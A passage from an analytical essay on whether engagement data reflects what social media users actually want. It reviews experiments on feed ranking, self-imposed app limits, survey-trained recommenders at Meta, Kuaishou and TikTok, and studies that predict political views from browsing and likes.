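Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave some support for the loop when he responded to the study in August 2026. He confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies, but said, "This is no longer true." In his statement, quoted by 404 Media, he said the part of the system that predicted replies had been the largest source of posts designed to provoke anger. In July, X had multiplied that part's weight by 15 for posts by friends, and Bier claimed that this cut posts designed to provoke anger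 to about a tenth of their earlier level. He gave no data. If he is right, X has changed its feed considerably since the 2024 figures were collected, and much of a mismatch can depend on one engineering decision.

X could also let users state their values directly. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave people controls for weighting the values they wanted in their feeds. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, the resulting feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from their engagement-based feeds. Epstein, who worked on both studies, calls the prospect of "value echo chambers" scary, and Milli and colleagues' simulated feed raises much the same worry.

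### Articles people want and articles they would like to want

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) changed what people read in an experiment with 6,488 participants, which neither the Twitter survey nor the study of values did. They first asked a separate group of 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read various news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They used the answers to train two models, one to predict each kind of preference.

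New participants reacted to 42 articles, and the researchers then recommended one of ten others to each person. One group was recommended the article ranked highest by the model of actual preferences, another the article ranked highest by the model of ideal preferences, and a control group a random article. Participants chose between reading the recommended article and a random one. Everyone then read the recommended article regardless of their choice, so the later ratings do not come only from people who had chosen it.

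The two models often agreed. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom they did not.

| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyment, out of 7 | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Feeling better off afterwards, out of 7 | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Time well spent, out of 7 | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again, out of 7 | 3.30 | 3.48 |

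In a typical disagreement, one model recommended a salacious paternity scandal and the other recommended tips on personal finance. People were more likely to choose the article they "actually" wanted and enjoyed it more, but felt that the other kind did them more good. Both kinds of recommendation did better than random articles on every measure. A model of what people are drawn to therefore also captures part of what they value, and the two conflict when the system has to pick one item over another. But the experiment does not test ordinary click data, because Khambatta and colleagues trained even the "actual" model on survey answers.

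### Time people would rather not spend

The comparisons so far concern what people see, but platforms also treat longer visits as a sign of satisfaction. The theories of a divided user described earlier suggest that this could be badly wrong. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured the size of this error for about 2,000 American adults with Android phones.

In 2020, participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers gave some of them, chosen at random, a feature that let them set a daily limit on each app. A new limit took effect the following day, and once a user reached it, the phone closed the app. Unlike the limits built into ordinary phones, most versions of this feature did not let users override a limit immediately.

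Participants did not have to set limits and were not paid for doing so, but 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Having the feature reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep it for three weeks, which they would have had no reason to do if they could stick to their plans without help.

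A separate, randomly assigned treatment paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and their use fell by 56 minutes a day. Using the apps less apparently weakened the habit. Their use was still 19 minutes a day below the control group's in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes below in the three weeks after that.

Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in an economic model. If a woman watches more tonight than she planned, she strengthens the habit and will want to watch more tomorrow, when she may again exceed her plan. Permanently removing the self-control problem should therefore reduce use by more than the limits did in 12 weeks. Using the model, they estimate a long-run reduction of 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent of use.

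The 22 minutes come from comparing randomly assigned groups, while the 48 minutes also depend on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds. The researchers assumed that the limits removed the whole self-control problem. If the limits removed only part of it, the true figure would be higher.

Excess use varies too much between people for an analyst to correct viewing logs by subtracting 31 per cent from everyone's total. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later summary, reports an estimated excess of less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. About 42 per cent had said at the start that they did not want to change how much they used their phones.

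The experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when people were using their phones more, and before short videos spread across most platforms. The participants had volunteered, and their average age was 34. Weighting the results to resemble the national population increased the estimated effect of self-control problems. Adding a limit feature to an app would probably have a smaller effect than the experiment did, because the surveys guided participants to set limits that matched the use they considered ideal.

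People can want to use a platform less and still want to keep it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the excess use costs Americans about $20 billion a year, while estimates from other research of a single platform's benefit to its American users range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion. People who received the payments reported slightly better well-being, mostly because they could concentrate better, but no significant change in happiness or life satisfaction.

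### Platforms that users would rather abolish

When researchers estimate what a platform is worth to a user, they normally assume that everyone else will keep using it. This matters if she uses it partly to avoid being left out. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) measured the value of TikTok and Instagram with and without this assumption.

In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to deactivate an account for four weeks. The researchers would later draw an amount at random and offer it only to a student whose answers implied that she would accept it. A student who overstated her price could therefore miss an offer she would have liked, and one who understated it could have to accept too little.

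If other students kept using the platforms, users wanted an average of $55 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. About 90 per cent put a positive value on their own access. However, users were willing to pay an average of $24 to have the TikTok accounts of all participating students on the campus deactivated, and $6 for Instagram. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's presence.

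These amounts can be combined. The table sets the value of a campus without the platform at zero.

| Situation for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on campus uses it | $0 | $0 |
| She and the others use it | −$24 | −$6 |
| The others use it and she does not | −$79 | −$53 |

A student who compares the last two rows will keep her account, even if she has no problem with self-control. Her log accurately reflects her preference between the options she has. No individual user can choose the option in the first row, so her log contains nothing about it, and better analysis of her clicks would not reveal that she would rather be rid of the platform.

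Among users who wanted the platform gone, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, which 76 per cent gave for Instagram and 40 per cent for TikTok. Non-users, who do not appear in the platforms' engagement data, were even keener to see the platforms go. Among them, 83 per cent would pay something for a campus-wide deactivation of TikTok, and 56 per cent for Instagram.

Students on a campus are unusually close to one another, so the fear of missing out may be stronger among them than among older users. Going without a platform for four weeks also differs from never having had it. The averages obscure disagreement too, since 40 per cent of TikTok users did not put a negative value on the platform's existence.

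### Whether people flatter themselves in surveys

One objection to these findings is that people may give answers that make them look good. They may tell a researcher that they dislike angry politics and waste too much time online, but keep reading angry posts and spending as much time online as before. This objection weakens some of the findings much more than others.

The wish to look good affects the values questionnaire most. Almost anyone would like to appear caring, and X's algorithm gave posts about caring less of a boost than most other posts. If participants exaggerated how much they cared, the correlation between their values and the amplified posts would look lower than it was, so the size of the reported −0.150 is doubtful. Exaggeration is a poorer explanation of why the same answers agreed with the accounts people followed and the posts they liked, though people can also follow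 and repost to look good to others.

The ratings of political tweets are vulnerable too, since people may say they dislike anger because it is respectable to do so. Milli and colleagues also asked participants to judge the anger and hostility in each tweet, which may have made them more critical than they would be while scrolling. We can put a rough limit on how much pretence affected the ratings. Out of 100 political tweets in the chronological feed, 52 were angry and participants rejected 16. Suppose all 16 rejections came from people pretending to dislike anger, so that they rejected 31 per cent of the angry tweets for this reason. At the same rate, the 62 angry tweets per 100 in the ranked feed would have produced about 19 rejections, but participants rejected 22. Pretence would explain only about half of the six-point difference between the feeds, unless people pretended more about the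 angriest tweets.

The simulated feed is further evidence that participants were fairly candid. If they had been trying to impress a researcher, they would presumably have rejected attacks on their opponents as well as attacks on their friends, but they kept accepting attacks on their opponents. Pretence also seems unlikely to explain the small overall preference for the ranked feed, since few people think that preferring it makes them look virtuous.

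Khambatta and colleagues' participants would obviously have been tempted to say that financial advice had left them better off than gossip, though they did admit to enjoying the advice less. They also said they would pay about 19 per cent more for the service that followed their ideals, but they were not asked to actually pay.

The student experiment, which put money at stake, does not show the pattern expected if people routinely exaggerated their dislike of social media. With money involved, 60 per cent of users put a negative value on TikTok and 46 per cent on Instagram. Exaggeration should have produced higher shares for both when Bursztyn and colleagues simply asked users whether they would prefer a world without the platform. The share was higher for Instagram, at 57 per cent, but lower for TikTok, at 33 per cent. The two questions differ, however, since the one involving money concerned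 a campus for four weeks and the other concerned the whole world. Only 5 per cent preferred a world without Maps, an app without a social side that the researchers included for comparison, so participants were not condemning technology in general. A student may still have treated the question about the whole campus partly as a chance to express an opinion, because her answer alone was unlikely to decide what happened to everyone.

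Self-imposed limits are the hardest evidence to dismiss, because the phones recorded what people did after setting them. Allcott and colleagues consider whether participants set limits to please the researchers, which earlier work suggests can happen when people sign up once for an unfamiliar commitment. Here, participants who had done so could have raised their limits starting the next day, but most people who set limits kept them in place for weeks. Those who used the limits were also more likely to show other signs of wanting help with self-control. Allcott and colleagues also estimated how much of a self-control problem people thought they had from how much they valued being paid to use their phones less. This estimate was even larger than the one based on the limits.

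The objection therefore does little to weaken the finding of a 22-minute daily reduction. The 48-minute estimate does not rest on flattering answers either, but its accuracy depends on the model used to produce it. Based on the smaller figure alone, a company that assumed owners wanted to spend all the time they spent on these phones would have overstated the time they wanted to spend by at least a sixth of the total it recorded.

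## Using direct answers from a few users to interpret behaviour

A platform with hundreds of millions of users cannot ask each of them about every video, but it can use a few users' answers to infer other people's wishes from their behaviour. It asks a random sample of users about particular videos and corrects for some people being more likely to answer than others. It then trains a model to predict the answers from behaviour, and applies the model to everyone it did not ask.

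### Asking a sample

A small sample is enough to estimate an average. If 39 per cent of videos match users' interests, a thousand answers about randomly chosen videos will typically give an estimate within about 1.5 percentage points of the true figure. Finding out which videos match which users takes many more answers, and a model to generalise from them.

Every day, Meta shows a one-question survey to randomly chosen users of Reels, Facebook's short-video feed: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" In a related study, *Retentive Relevance*, Meta researchers Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues also let surveys appear after videos that users had skipped. Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" only after the user has watched seven seconds or half of the video, according to Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire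 in Video Recommendation*. This ensures that people judge only videos they have properly seen, but the answers leave out videos that users swiped away after two seconds, which are probably among those they liked least.

Few users answer survey questions. Kuaishou attaches the questionnaire to about 0.5 per cent of views, and users click on fewer than 2 per cent of the questionnaires, so the company gets fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports a similar difficulty at POPROX, an academic news recommender. Many of its newsletter readers look at the headlines without opening any articles, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether they are satisfied. The researchers hoped that weekly surveys would provide this information, but very few readers completed them.

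### Correcting for who answers

Suppose a platform asks 100,000 users whether they are satisfied with a video. Half are enthusiasts, of whom 4 per cent answer, and 60 per cent of those say yes. The other half are casual users, of whom 1 per cent answer, and 30 per cent of those say yes. The platform receives 2,500 answers, of which 54 per cent are positive. If the people who answered are typical of their groups, only 45 per cent of all users are satisfied. The survey figure is too high because enthusiasts gave four-fifths of the answers but are half of the users.

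The remedy is the same inverse propensity weighting that analysts use to correct clicks for position. Each enthusiast's answer counts 25 times and each casual user's 100 times:

$$\frac{1{,}200\times25+150\times100}{2{,}000\times25+500\times100}=0.45$$

*USM* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how TikTok uses such weighting when it trains a model on survey answers. A separate model estimates the chance that a user will answer, partly from how many surveys she has completed before. The researchers measured accuracy by how often the main model gave a higher score to a video that someone disliked than to one that someone did not. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Weighting raised accuracy from 74 to 77 per cent overall, and from 71 to 86 per cent for the quarter of cases in which an answer was least likely. It was less successful for a survey about sexual content. In the equivalent quarter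 of cases, the predicted rate of complaints was 74 per cent too low without weighting and still 46 per cent too low with it.

These tests can only use people who eventually answered. Weighting assumes that these people are as satisfied as similar users who did not answer, which is false if dissatisfaction itself makes people less likely to answer. In the example, suppose that satisfied users in each group are twice as likely to answer as dissatisfied ones. The true share of satisfied users is then about 30 per cent, but the weighted estimate is still 45 per cent.

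*Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) used the logs of a customer chat service to infer ratings for conversations that customers had not rated, and found that these customers had probably had worse experiences than those who left ratings. Statisticians have methods for cases where people's decision to answer depends on what their answer would be, but these require further assumptions. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) applied one such method to American survey data, and the correction was far larger for life satisfaction than for another question. A platform therefore cannot assume that a correction for one question will suit another.

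Some people also answer carelessly, a problem Yu and colleagues say they have not yet solved. Careless answers usually make behaviour look less informative than it is. Suppose a user's clicks match her real opinion on 90 posts in 100, so that each decision to click or not gives 0.53 bits of information about her opinion. If she answers a fifth of the survey questions at random, her clicks will match only about 82 of her 100 answers, and the measured information will fall to 0.32 bits.

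### What survey answers added at Facebook

Figures that Meta published for Reels in January 2026 can be used to estimate how much a model can gain from such answers. Facebook had previously used rules of thumb to judge which videos matched a user's interests. The new model takes the main ranking system's existing predictions about each user and video, adds features describing the user's behaviour and the video's content, and learns which combinations go with which survey answers. For training, Meta reduced the five possible answers to two, in effect "match" and "no match".

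| Measure | Old rules | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all videos classified correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision: share of predicted matches that were real | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of real matches that were found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Meta did not express these results in bits, but the published figures are enough for a calculation. Let $a$ be accuracy, $p$ precision, $r$ recall and $b$ the share of videos that really matched. The errors consist of missed matches, $b(1-r)$, and false matches, $br(1/p-1)$. Together they must equal $1-a$, so

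$$b=\frac{1-a}{(1-r)+r\left(\frac1p-1\right)}$$

The old rules' figures give $b=0.392$ and the new model's give 0.394, so both imply that about 39 per cent of videos matched users' interests. The rest of the numbers follow from $b$.

| Out of 1,000 videos | Old rules | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Real matches found | 178 | 260 |
| Real matches missed | 214 | 133 |
| False matches | 191 | 152 |
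| Videos correctly classified as "no match" | 417 | 455 |
| Information per video | 0.014 bits | 0.12 bits |

If we know only that 39 per cent of videos match, our uncertainty about each video is 0.97 bits. Under the old rules, 48 per cent of the videos predicted to match did so, but so did 34 per cent of those predicted not to match, so the classification barely reduced the uncertainty. With the new model, the shares are 63 and 23 per cent, and the classification provides more than eight times as much information per video.

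The old rules were slightly less accurate than labelling every video "no match", which would have been right 61 per cent of the time. Anyone who checked only the total could have missed this, because errors in both directions largely cancelled out and the rules predicted 369 matches per 1,000 videos when there were about 392.

Behavioural data can therefore contain much more about people's preferences than simple rules extract from it. Facebook needed direct answers to find this information, because a log of views and likes does not show which patterns go with real interest. Some of the gain may come from features that describe the videos rather than users' behaviour. But the model's full output probably carries more than 0.12 bits, because it gives a probability for each video, and reducing that to a yes or no usually discards information.

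Even so, one truthful answer is worth about eight of the model's predictions. More than a third of the predicted matches are wrong, and the model misses a third of the real ones. Meta also says it still needs to serve people with sparse histories better. The model's errors matter less when estimating what users want on average than when deciding what to show one user.

The figures also depend on the benchmark. Facebook asks about interests immediately after a video, so the 0.12 bits concern the viewer's opinion at that moment. The figure for what she would say the next day could be quite different.

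Meta now gives videos with high predicted interest a modest boost and demotes those with low predicted interest. In tests on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.8 per cent and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. Because satisfaction and engagement both rose, Meta did not have to choose between them. A change that improved ratings but shortened visits would better test how much weight the company gives to users' answers.

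### Why Kuaishou's answers agree with behaviour

Questionnaire answers at Kuaishou are so rare that they would have little effect in ordinary training, where behavioural data would far outnumber them. Li and colleagues therefore added to the ranking model a small set of parameters that only questionnaire answers can change. The main model uses the output of these parameters. A further training step takes pairs of videos, one that satisfied a user and one that did not, and trains the main model to rank the satisfying one higher. In a seven-day test in two settings, "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7 and 1.1 per cent, while time in the app rose by 0.4 and 0.3 per cent.

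Li and colleagues checked the questionnaire's validity by comparing users' answers with their behaviour. Users showed more positive behaviour than their own average on videos they called satisfying, and less on videos they called dissatisfying. The researchers describe this as a strong correlation that supports using the answers in training. The test is slightly odd because they introduced the questionnaire on the grounds that behaviour is a noisy and biased guide to satisfaction, and perfect agreement between the two would make the questionnaire unnecessary.

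A clear difference in averages can also give very little information about any single video. In the earlier example with 60 matches in 100, the woman was 50 per cent more likely to click on a post she endorsed than on one she didn't, but each decision carried only 0.03 bits of information.

A later Kuaishou study, *Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2026), looked at where behaviour is most misleading. Different signals often conflict, as when a user seems likely to finish a video but unlikely to like it. The researchers' model estimates its uncertainty about each video, and they trained it to be less certain when the signals disagree. Across 3 million samples, this uncertainty had a correlation of 0.65 with the gap between the ranking implied by behaviour and the one implied by questionnaire answers.

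Conflicting signals are therefore a useful warning, and a platform could use more of its limited survey questions to ask about the videos that produce them. Its sample would then contain too many difficult cases, so it would have to give those answers less weight when estimating overall satisfaction.

### Choosing a question because it predicts return visits

Platforms also have to choose what to ask. Bakhshi and colleagues (ICWSM 2026) tested a question they call Retentive Relevance, which asks how likely the user is to come back to the platform "to view more posts like this". They compared it with two other questions, including the one used for Facebook's model, and collected between 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each across 18 countries.

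They then tried to predict whether users would return the next day. The basic model already included extensive data about each user, such as 28 days of past engagement and the same day's activity.

| Answer added to the model | Accuracy in predicting next-day return |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | 83.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% |
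| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 78.2% |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. Answers to it were also only weakly related to behaviour, with mutual information below 0.15 for each of the standard engagement signals. Even if that figure is in natural-logarithm units, it is less than 0.22 bits, while an answer on a five-point scale can hold up to 2.3 bits. Several signals together could reveal more about the answer.

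This question asks people to predict what they will do, so a company that wants return visits has good reason to prefer it. But people can predict habits they dislike. The woman who loses sleep over gossip videos might honestly say that she is "very likely" to come back for more and that the last one was "barely" worth her time. A company that chose survey questions by how well the answers predicted next-day return would keep the first question and drop the one that asks whether the video was worth her time.

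Selecting survey questions because they predict return visits would undo much of the reason for asking users directly. Return visits are themselves engagement, which earlier evidence showed to be a doubtful measure of what people want. Phone owners used apps for longer than they wished, and students kept TikTok accounts while preferring a campus without TikTok. A survey question selected to predict such behaviour will tend to have the same faults.

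The study's correlations give an idea of what might be lost. Users' average answers about returning and about whether videos were worth their time had a correlation of 0.63, so they shared about 40 per cent of their variation. The correlation was 0.69 for content such as learning and do-it-yourself, but only 0.51 (about 26 per cent shared variation) for content such as celebrities, technology and fashion. The forecast is thus a poorer substitute for the judgement with the kind of video that the woman regrets. Part of the gap may be random noise in the answers, which lowers any correlation.

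The system ranked videos using predicted answers to the new question. It boosted a video when the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 76 per cent, demoted it when the chance was below 38 per cent and left the rest alone. Over 14 days, reports, negative feedback and "not interested" clicks fell by between 1.4 and 2.6 per cent, which suggests that users were a little less annoyed by what they saw. Sessions per user rose by 0.03 per cent. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that a test this short cannot establish long-term value to users.

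Even if the goal is to increase return visits, the question whose answers best predict them may not be the best one to ask. The question about interests did not significantly improve the forecasts, yet Meta reports that retention improved when it used a model of the answers to rank Reels. Answers can help a platform find better videos even if they poorly predict whether a particular person returns tomorrow. It would be safer to choose the question by how well its answers agree with what people say after more thought, and to report return visits separately.

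### Using a rare button as an anchor

Some platforms already have a button that works rather like a survey answer. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, used "See less often", which Twitter users could press on a notification about a tweet. They assumed that users never press it on a notification they value. They call the button an anchor because it connects all the other behaviour to value.

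Suppose users press the button on 1 per cent of notifications, and half of all notifications are unwanted. They must then press it on 2 per cent of the unwanted ones. If they press it on 0.6 per cent of the notifications they open and 0.1 per cent of those they retweet, an analyst can estimate the unwanted share in each group:

$$\frac{0.6}{2}=30\%\qquad\frac{0.1}{2}=5\%$$

Retweeting is therefore better evidence of value than opening, and the analyst learned this without surveying anyone, from a button that users rarely press.

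The calculation assumes that people are equally likely to press the button whatever else they have done. Milli and colleagues found that this assumption was wrong on Twitter. Users were more likely to press the button after opening a notification, probably because they needed to see the tweet before judging it. If users press the button on 6 per cent of the unwanted notifications they open, instead of 2 per cent, the estimated share of opened notifications that are unwanted falls from 30 to 10 per cent.

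This correction greatly changed the estimates from real data, which covered millions of users over three days. The model's starting probability that a user valued a notification was 50 per cent.

| What the user did | Estimated chance of value without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Watched a video | 25% | 77% |
| Followed a link | 32% | 84% |
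| Replied | 57% | 93% |

The plausibility of the right-hand column is weak evidence that it is correct, because Milli and colleagues expected every action except opting out of notifications to be a good sign and revised the model when it implied otherwise. They also assumed the starting figure of 50 per cent and that notifications sent at random had no value. The ordering of the behaviours is more trustworthy than the percentages, which are too uncertain to convert into bits.

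Milli and colleagues point out that a "favourite" would be a poor anchor, since people favourite tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. They suggest checking their measure against survey answers, among other things, rather than judging it by whether it increases engagement, because they designed it to differ from engagement. The 93 per cent figure for replies particularly needs such a check, given the later finding that the posts people replied to on X hardly reflected their values.

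### Ranking a feed by stated values

With an anchor, a platform asks nothing and infers everything from behaviour. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues came close to the opposite in their experiments on X, asking each user what she valued and ranking posts by the answer. A language model scored every post from 0 to 6 on each of 19 values. If $v_k$ is a post's score on value $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight for that value, from −1 to 1, the post's total is

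$$\sum_{k=1}^{19} w_k v_k$$

If a user gives caring a weight of 1, wealth −0.5 and everything else 0, a post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for wealth gets a total of 3. It would appear above a post that scores 2 for caring and 0 for wealth, which gets a total of 2.

In one version, users set the weights with 19 sliders, each with nine positions. A full set of slider settings holds at most $19\log_2 9\approx60$ bits, fewer than the 102 bits in a single row of the VK log. These settings can reorder any number of posts because the language model connects the values to the content.

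Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could tell the resulting feeds from X's own ranking of the same pool of posts. In one experiment, 141 participants completed a 57-item questionnaire about their values. The researchers ranked posts by one of each person's most important values, then asked which of two unlabelled feeds contained more of it. Participants chose correctly in 76 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In the other experiment, 250 participants used the sliders. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 73 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for those who moved several, so more detailed instructions made it harder for users to see whether the system had followed them.

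The slider settings agreed moderately with the questionnaire answers, with an average correlation of 0.39. This is reasonable, since a person may value tradition without wanting to read about it every day.

For the 47 people who could adjust all the sliders, the order of posts in the new feeds had an average rank correlation of only 0.06 with X's order, so the two agreed about which of two posts should come first roughly 53 per cent of the time. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. The result fits the mismatch found on X, but it shows only that the two orders were nearly unrelated. X also ranks posts by a user's interests and the accounts she likes, which she may care about just as much.

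The new feeds still depended partly on behaviour. All the posts came from X's "For You" feed, so the algorithm had already selected them, largely for predicted engagement. If a user valued achievement and no post in the pool expressed it, adjusting the sliders could not show her one that did.

Participants had to recognise the feed that followed their instructions, which is not the same as preferring it. They all lived in the United States and used the system in a single session. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues say a longer study would be needed to learn whether and when people would choose such a feed over one ranked for engagement.

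## Testing whether browsing and likes reveal political views

Platforms mostly use behaviour to decide what to show someone next. Everyday behaviour might also reveal people's views on public questions, such as which party should govern or how many immigrants to admit. Researchers have tested this by trying to predict people's political views from records of what they do online.

### Three months of browsing

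*Predicting political attitudes from web tracking data* (Kirkizh, Ulloa and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 million page visits by 1,003 people in Germany with their survey answers. A market research company logged the visits between March and June 2019. The survey covered 15 attitudes, including trust in parliament, support for European integration, beliefs about immigrants and crime, and interest in politics.

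The researchers dropped visits shorter than a minute, which left 1.6 million, and sorted the websites into categories such as news, shopping, travel and gambling. They reduced each person's three months of browsing to a few dozen totals. They then predicted the attitudes from these totals using elastic net (a linear regression that shrinks unhelpful terms), random forest (which averages the predictions of many decision trees) and a simple baseline. They trained each model on nine-tenths of the participants, tested it on the rest, and rotated the groups until everyone had been in a test group.

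Random forest usually did best, but its predictions had a statistically significant correlation with people's answers for only two of the 15 attitudes. The median correlation was 0.15 for interest in politics and 0.13 for support for a democratic system. These results came from running the whole procedure three times with different random groups. When the researchers ran it ten times, only the result for interest in politics held up.

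To express a correlation $r$ in bits, an analyst can assume that the predictions and the answers jointly follow a normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of a bell curve. The mutual information is then

$$I=-\tfrac12\log_2(1-r^2)$$

or about 0.016 bits for a correlation of 0.15. The assumption is rough, because participants chose from only four answers about their interest in politics. An answer on that scale can hold up to 2 bits, more than 100 times what the model extracted. Under the same assumption, someone who used the model to guess whether a participant was in the more interested half of the sample would be right about 55 times in 100.

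The log contained much more information than that. If the average participant spent 33 seconds on each of 18,000 pages, they browsed for about 167 hours. At the rate of 100 bits an hour estimated earlier for another group of German web users, the participant's log would contain about 17,000 bits of information about which sites they used.

Even where the correlations were significant, the models explained none of the variation in the answers, and guessing the sample average for everyone would have produced smaller squared errors. This can happen when predictions correlate with the answers but vary too much, so an observer would have to rescale them to obtain even the 0.016 bits. The same models predicted gender and age better, which suggests that the method can find patterns when the totals contain them.

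### Browsing and votes

Sorting websites into categories hides differences between them. For example, visits to the tabloid *Bild* and the broadsheet *Die Welt* both count as news. In *Predicting Voting Behavior Using Digital Trace Data*, Bach, Kern and colleagues (2019) kept individual sites and apps separate. They tracked 1,991 Germans on computers and phones for four months around the 2017 federal election and built 11,999 variables for each person, most of which measured time spent on a particular site or app.

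They used these to predict whether people were still undecided two or three weeks before the election, whether they voted, and whether they chose the AfD, a right-wing populist party, or the Greens. They expected these two parties' voters to be the easiest to recognise. The published error rates are enough to calculate how much information each prediction contains.

| Prediction from browsing and apps alone | Correct | Correct if always guessing the commoner answer | Bits per person |
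|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided before the election | 72% | 84% | 0.004 |
| Voted | 87% | 93% | 0.002 |
| Voted for the AfD | 80% | 87% | 0.015 |
| Voted for the Greens | 84% | 90% | 0.012 |

In every row, always guessing "not the AfD" would have produced more correct answers than using the data. Unlike that guess, the models' predictions do carry a little information. Among people the model labelled AfD voters, 26 per cent had voted for the party, compared with 11 per cent of the others. But each test involved only about 400 people, and in a sample that small, chance alone would produce about 0.002 bits of information, so the first two rows are hard to distinguish from zero.

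Bach and colleagues also report the AUC (area under the curve), which TikTok's researchers used for their survey model. For the Greens, this is the probability that the model gives a random Green voter a higher score than a random other voter, so guessing would yield 0.5. The AUC was 0.69 for the Greens and 0.58 for the AfD, compared with 0.86 for telling men from women and 0.87 for identifying people under 25.

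### One like on a politician's post

A much smaller amount of data can reveal more if it is directly about politics. In *Parsimonious Data*, Kristensen, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2017) asked Danes which of the nine parties in parliament they would vote for, then linked 659 respondents' answers to their public likes on Facebook posts by parties and politicians over two years. A model predicted the right party 43.9 per cent of the time from a person's latest political like alone, and 60.9 per cent of the time from all their political likes.

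Fano's inequality, which earlier turned the entropy of browsing into a limit on its predictability, also works in the other direction. If a model chooses among $N$ parties and is wrong with probability $e$, the information it has about a person's party $X$ is at least

$$I\ge H(X)-h(e)-e\log_2(N-1)$$

If nine parties are equally common, $H(X)=\log_2 9\approx3.17$ bits. For the latest like, $e=0.561$, so the minimum is $3.17-0.99-1.68\approx0.5$ bits.

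| What the model used | People | Correct party | Minimum bits, if parties are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers on background, values and current issues | 659 | 35.8% | 0.3 |
| Latest political like | 659 | 43.9% | 0.5 |
| All political likes | 659 | 60.9% | 1.0 |
| All political likes, people with at least seven | 468 | 70.8% | 1.4 |

Real parties differ in size, which makes voters' choices less uncertain to begin with and lowers the minimum. If three parties each had 22 per cent of the vote and the other six shared the rest equally, the minimum would be 0.18 bits for the latest like and 0.71 bits for the full history.

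The survey model is a fairly weak comparison, because it had 668 coefficients to estimate from 659 people. The likes needed little analysis, since choosing the party whose posts a person had liked most often gave the right answer about 56 per cent of the time.

However, only 23 per cent of Danes had liked a political post during the two years. If everyone else's records contained no information, 1.0 bits per person in this group would average about 0.24 bits per Dane. People who like politicians' posts are probably also more politically active than others, which may make their votes easier to predict.

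### Evidence that ordinary behaviour reveals more

Other studies have found much stronger links between politics and seemingly unrelated behaviour. In the best known, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used the Facebook likes of more than 58,000 volunteers. A model based on likes of all kinds distinguished Democrats from Republicans in 85 per cent of cases. Kosinski said in a University of Cambridge article that he believed the results would apply to a wider range of online behaviour.

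*Predicting Political Ideology from Digital Footprints* (Kitchener, Anantharama and colleagues, 2022) reports the 85 per cent as an AUC of 0.85 for 9,572 users who had stated their party, not as the share of people whom the model classified correctly. If the two parties are equally common and their members' scores follow bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to about 77 per cent correct guesses, or 0.22 bits per guess. That is still far more than either German study found.

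Kitchener and colleagues collected the posting histories of about 91,000 users of the discussion site Reddit who had labelled their own ideology in a forum for political jokes. They removed many of the most popular political forums from the data, then predicted users' ideology from how often they posted in the remaining ones, such as forums on games or music. The best model was right 90.6 per cent of the time about whether users were on the economic left or right, and 83.1 per cent of the time about whether they were libertarian or authoritarian on social questions. If both sides are equally common, these figures imply that posting patterns provide at least 0.55 bits of information about a user's economic position and 0.34 bits about their social position.

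The figures would probably be lower for the general public. The two-way tests left out centrists, who are presumably the hardest to place, though Kitchener and colleagues suspect that many self-described centrists are not revealing their views. The researchers also could not remove every political forum. They warn that people who label their ideology in a forum for political jokes may be unusually interested in politics, so their hobbies may be more closely tied to it.

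Two comparisons suggest that these reservations matter. *What's Not to Like?*, by Praet, Guess and colleagues, combined survey answers from more than 1,200 Americans with the Facebook pages they had liked. According to Kirkizh and colleagues, pages about politics were the strongest predictors of ideology there, while pages about sports, food and music had no significant effect. Bach and colleagues cite research on Twitter in which models correctly classified more than 90 per cent of very politically active users but only about 65 per cent of ordinary ones. If the two political sides are equally common, 90 per cent accuracy gives 0.53 bits of information about which side a user is on, and 65 per cent gives 0.07.

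### What language models can extract

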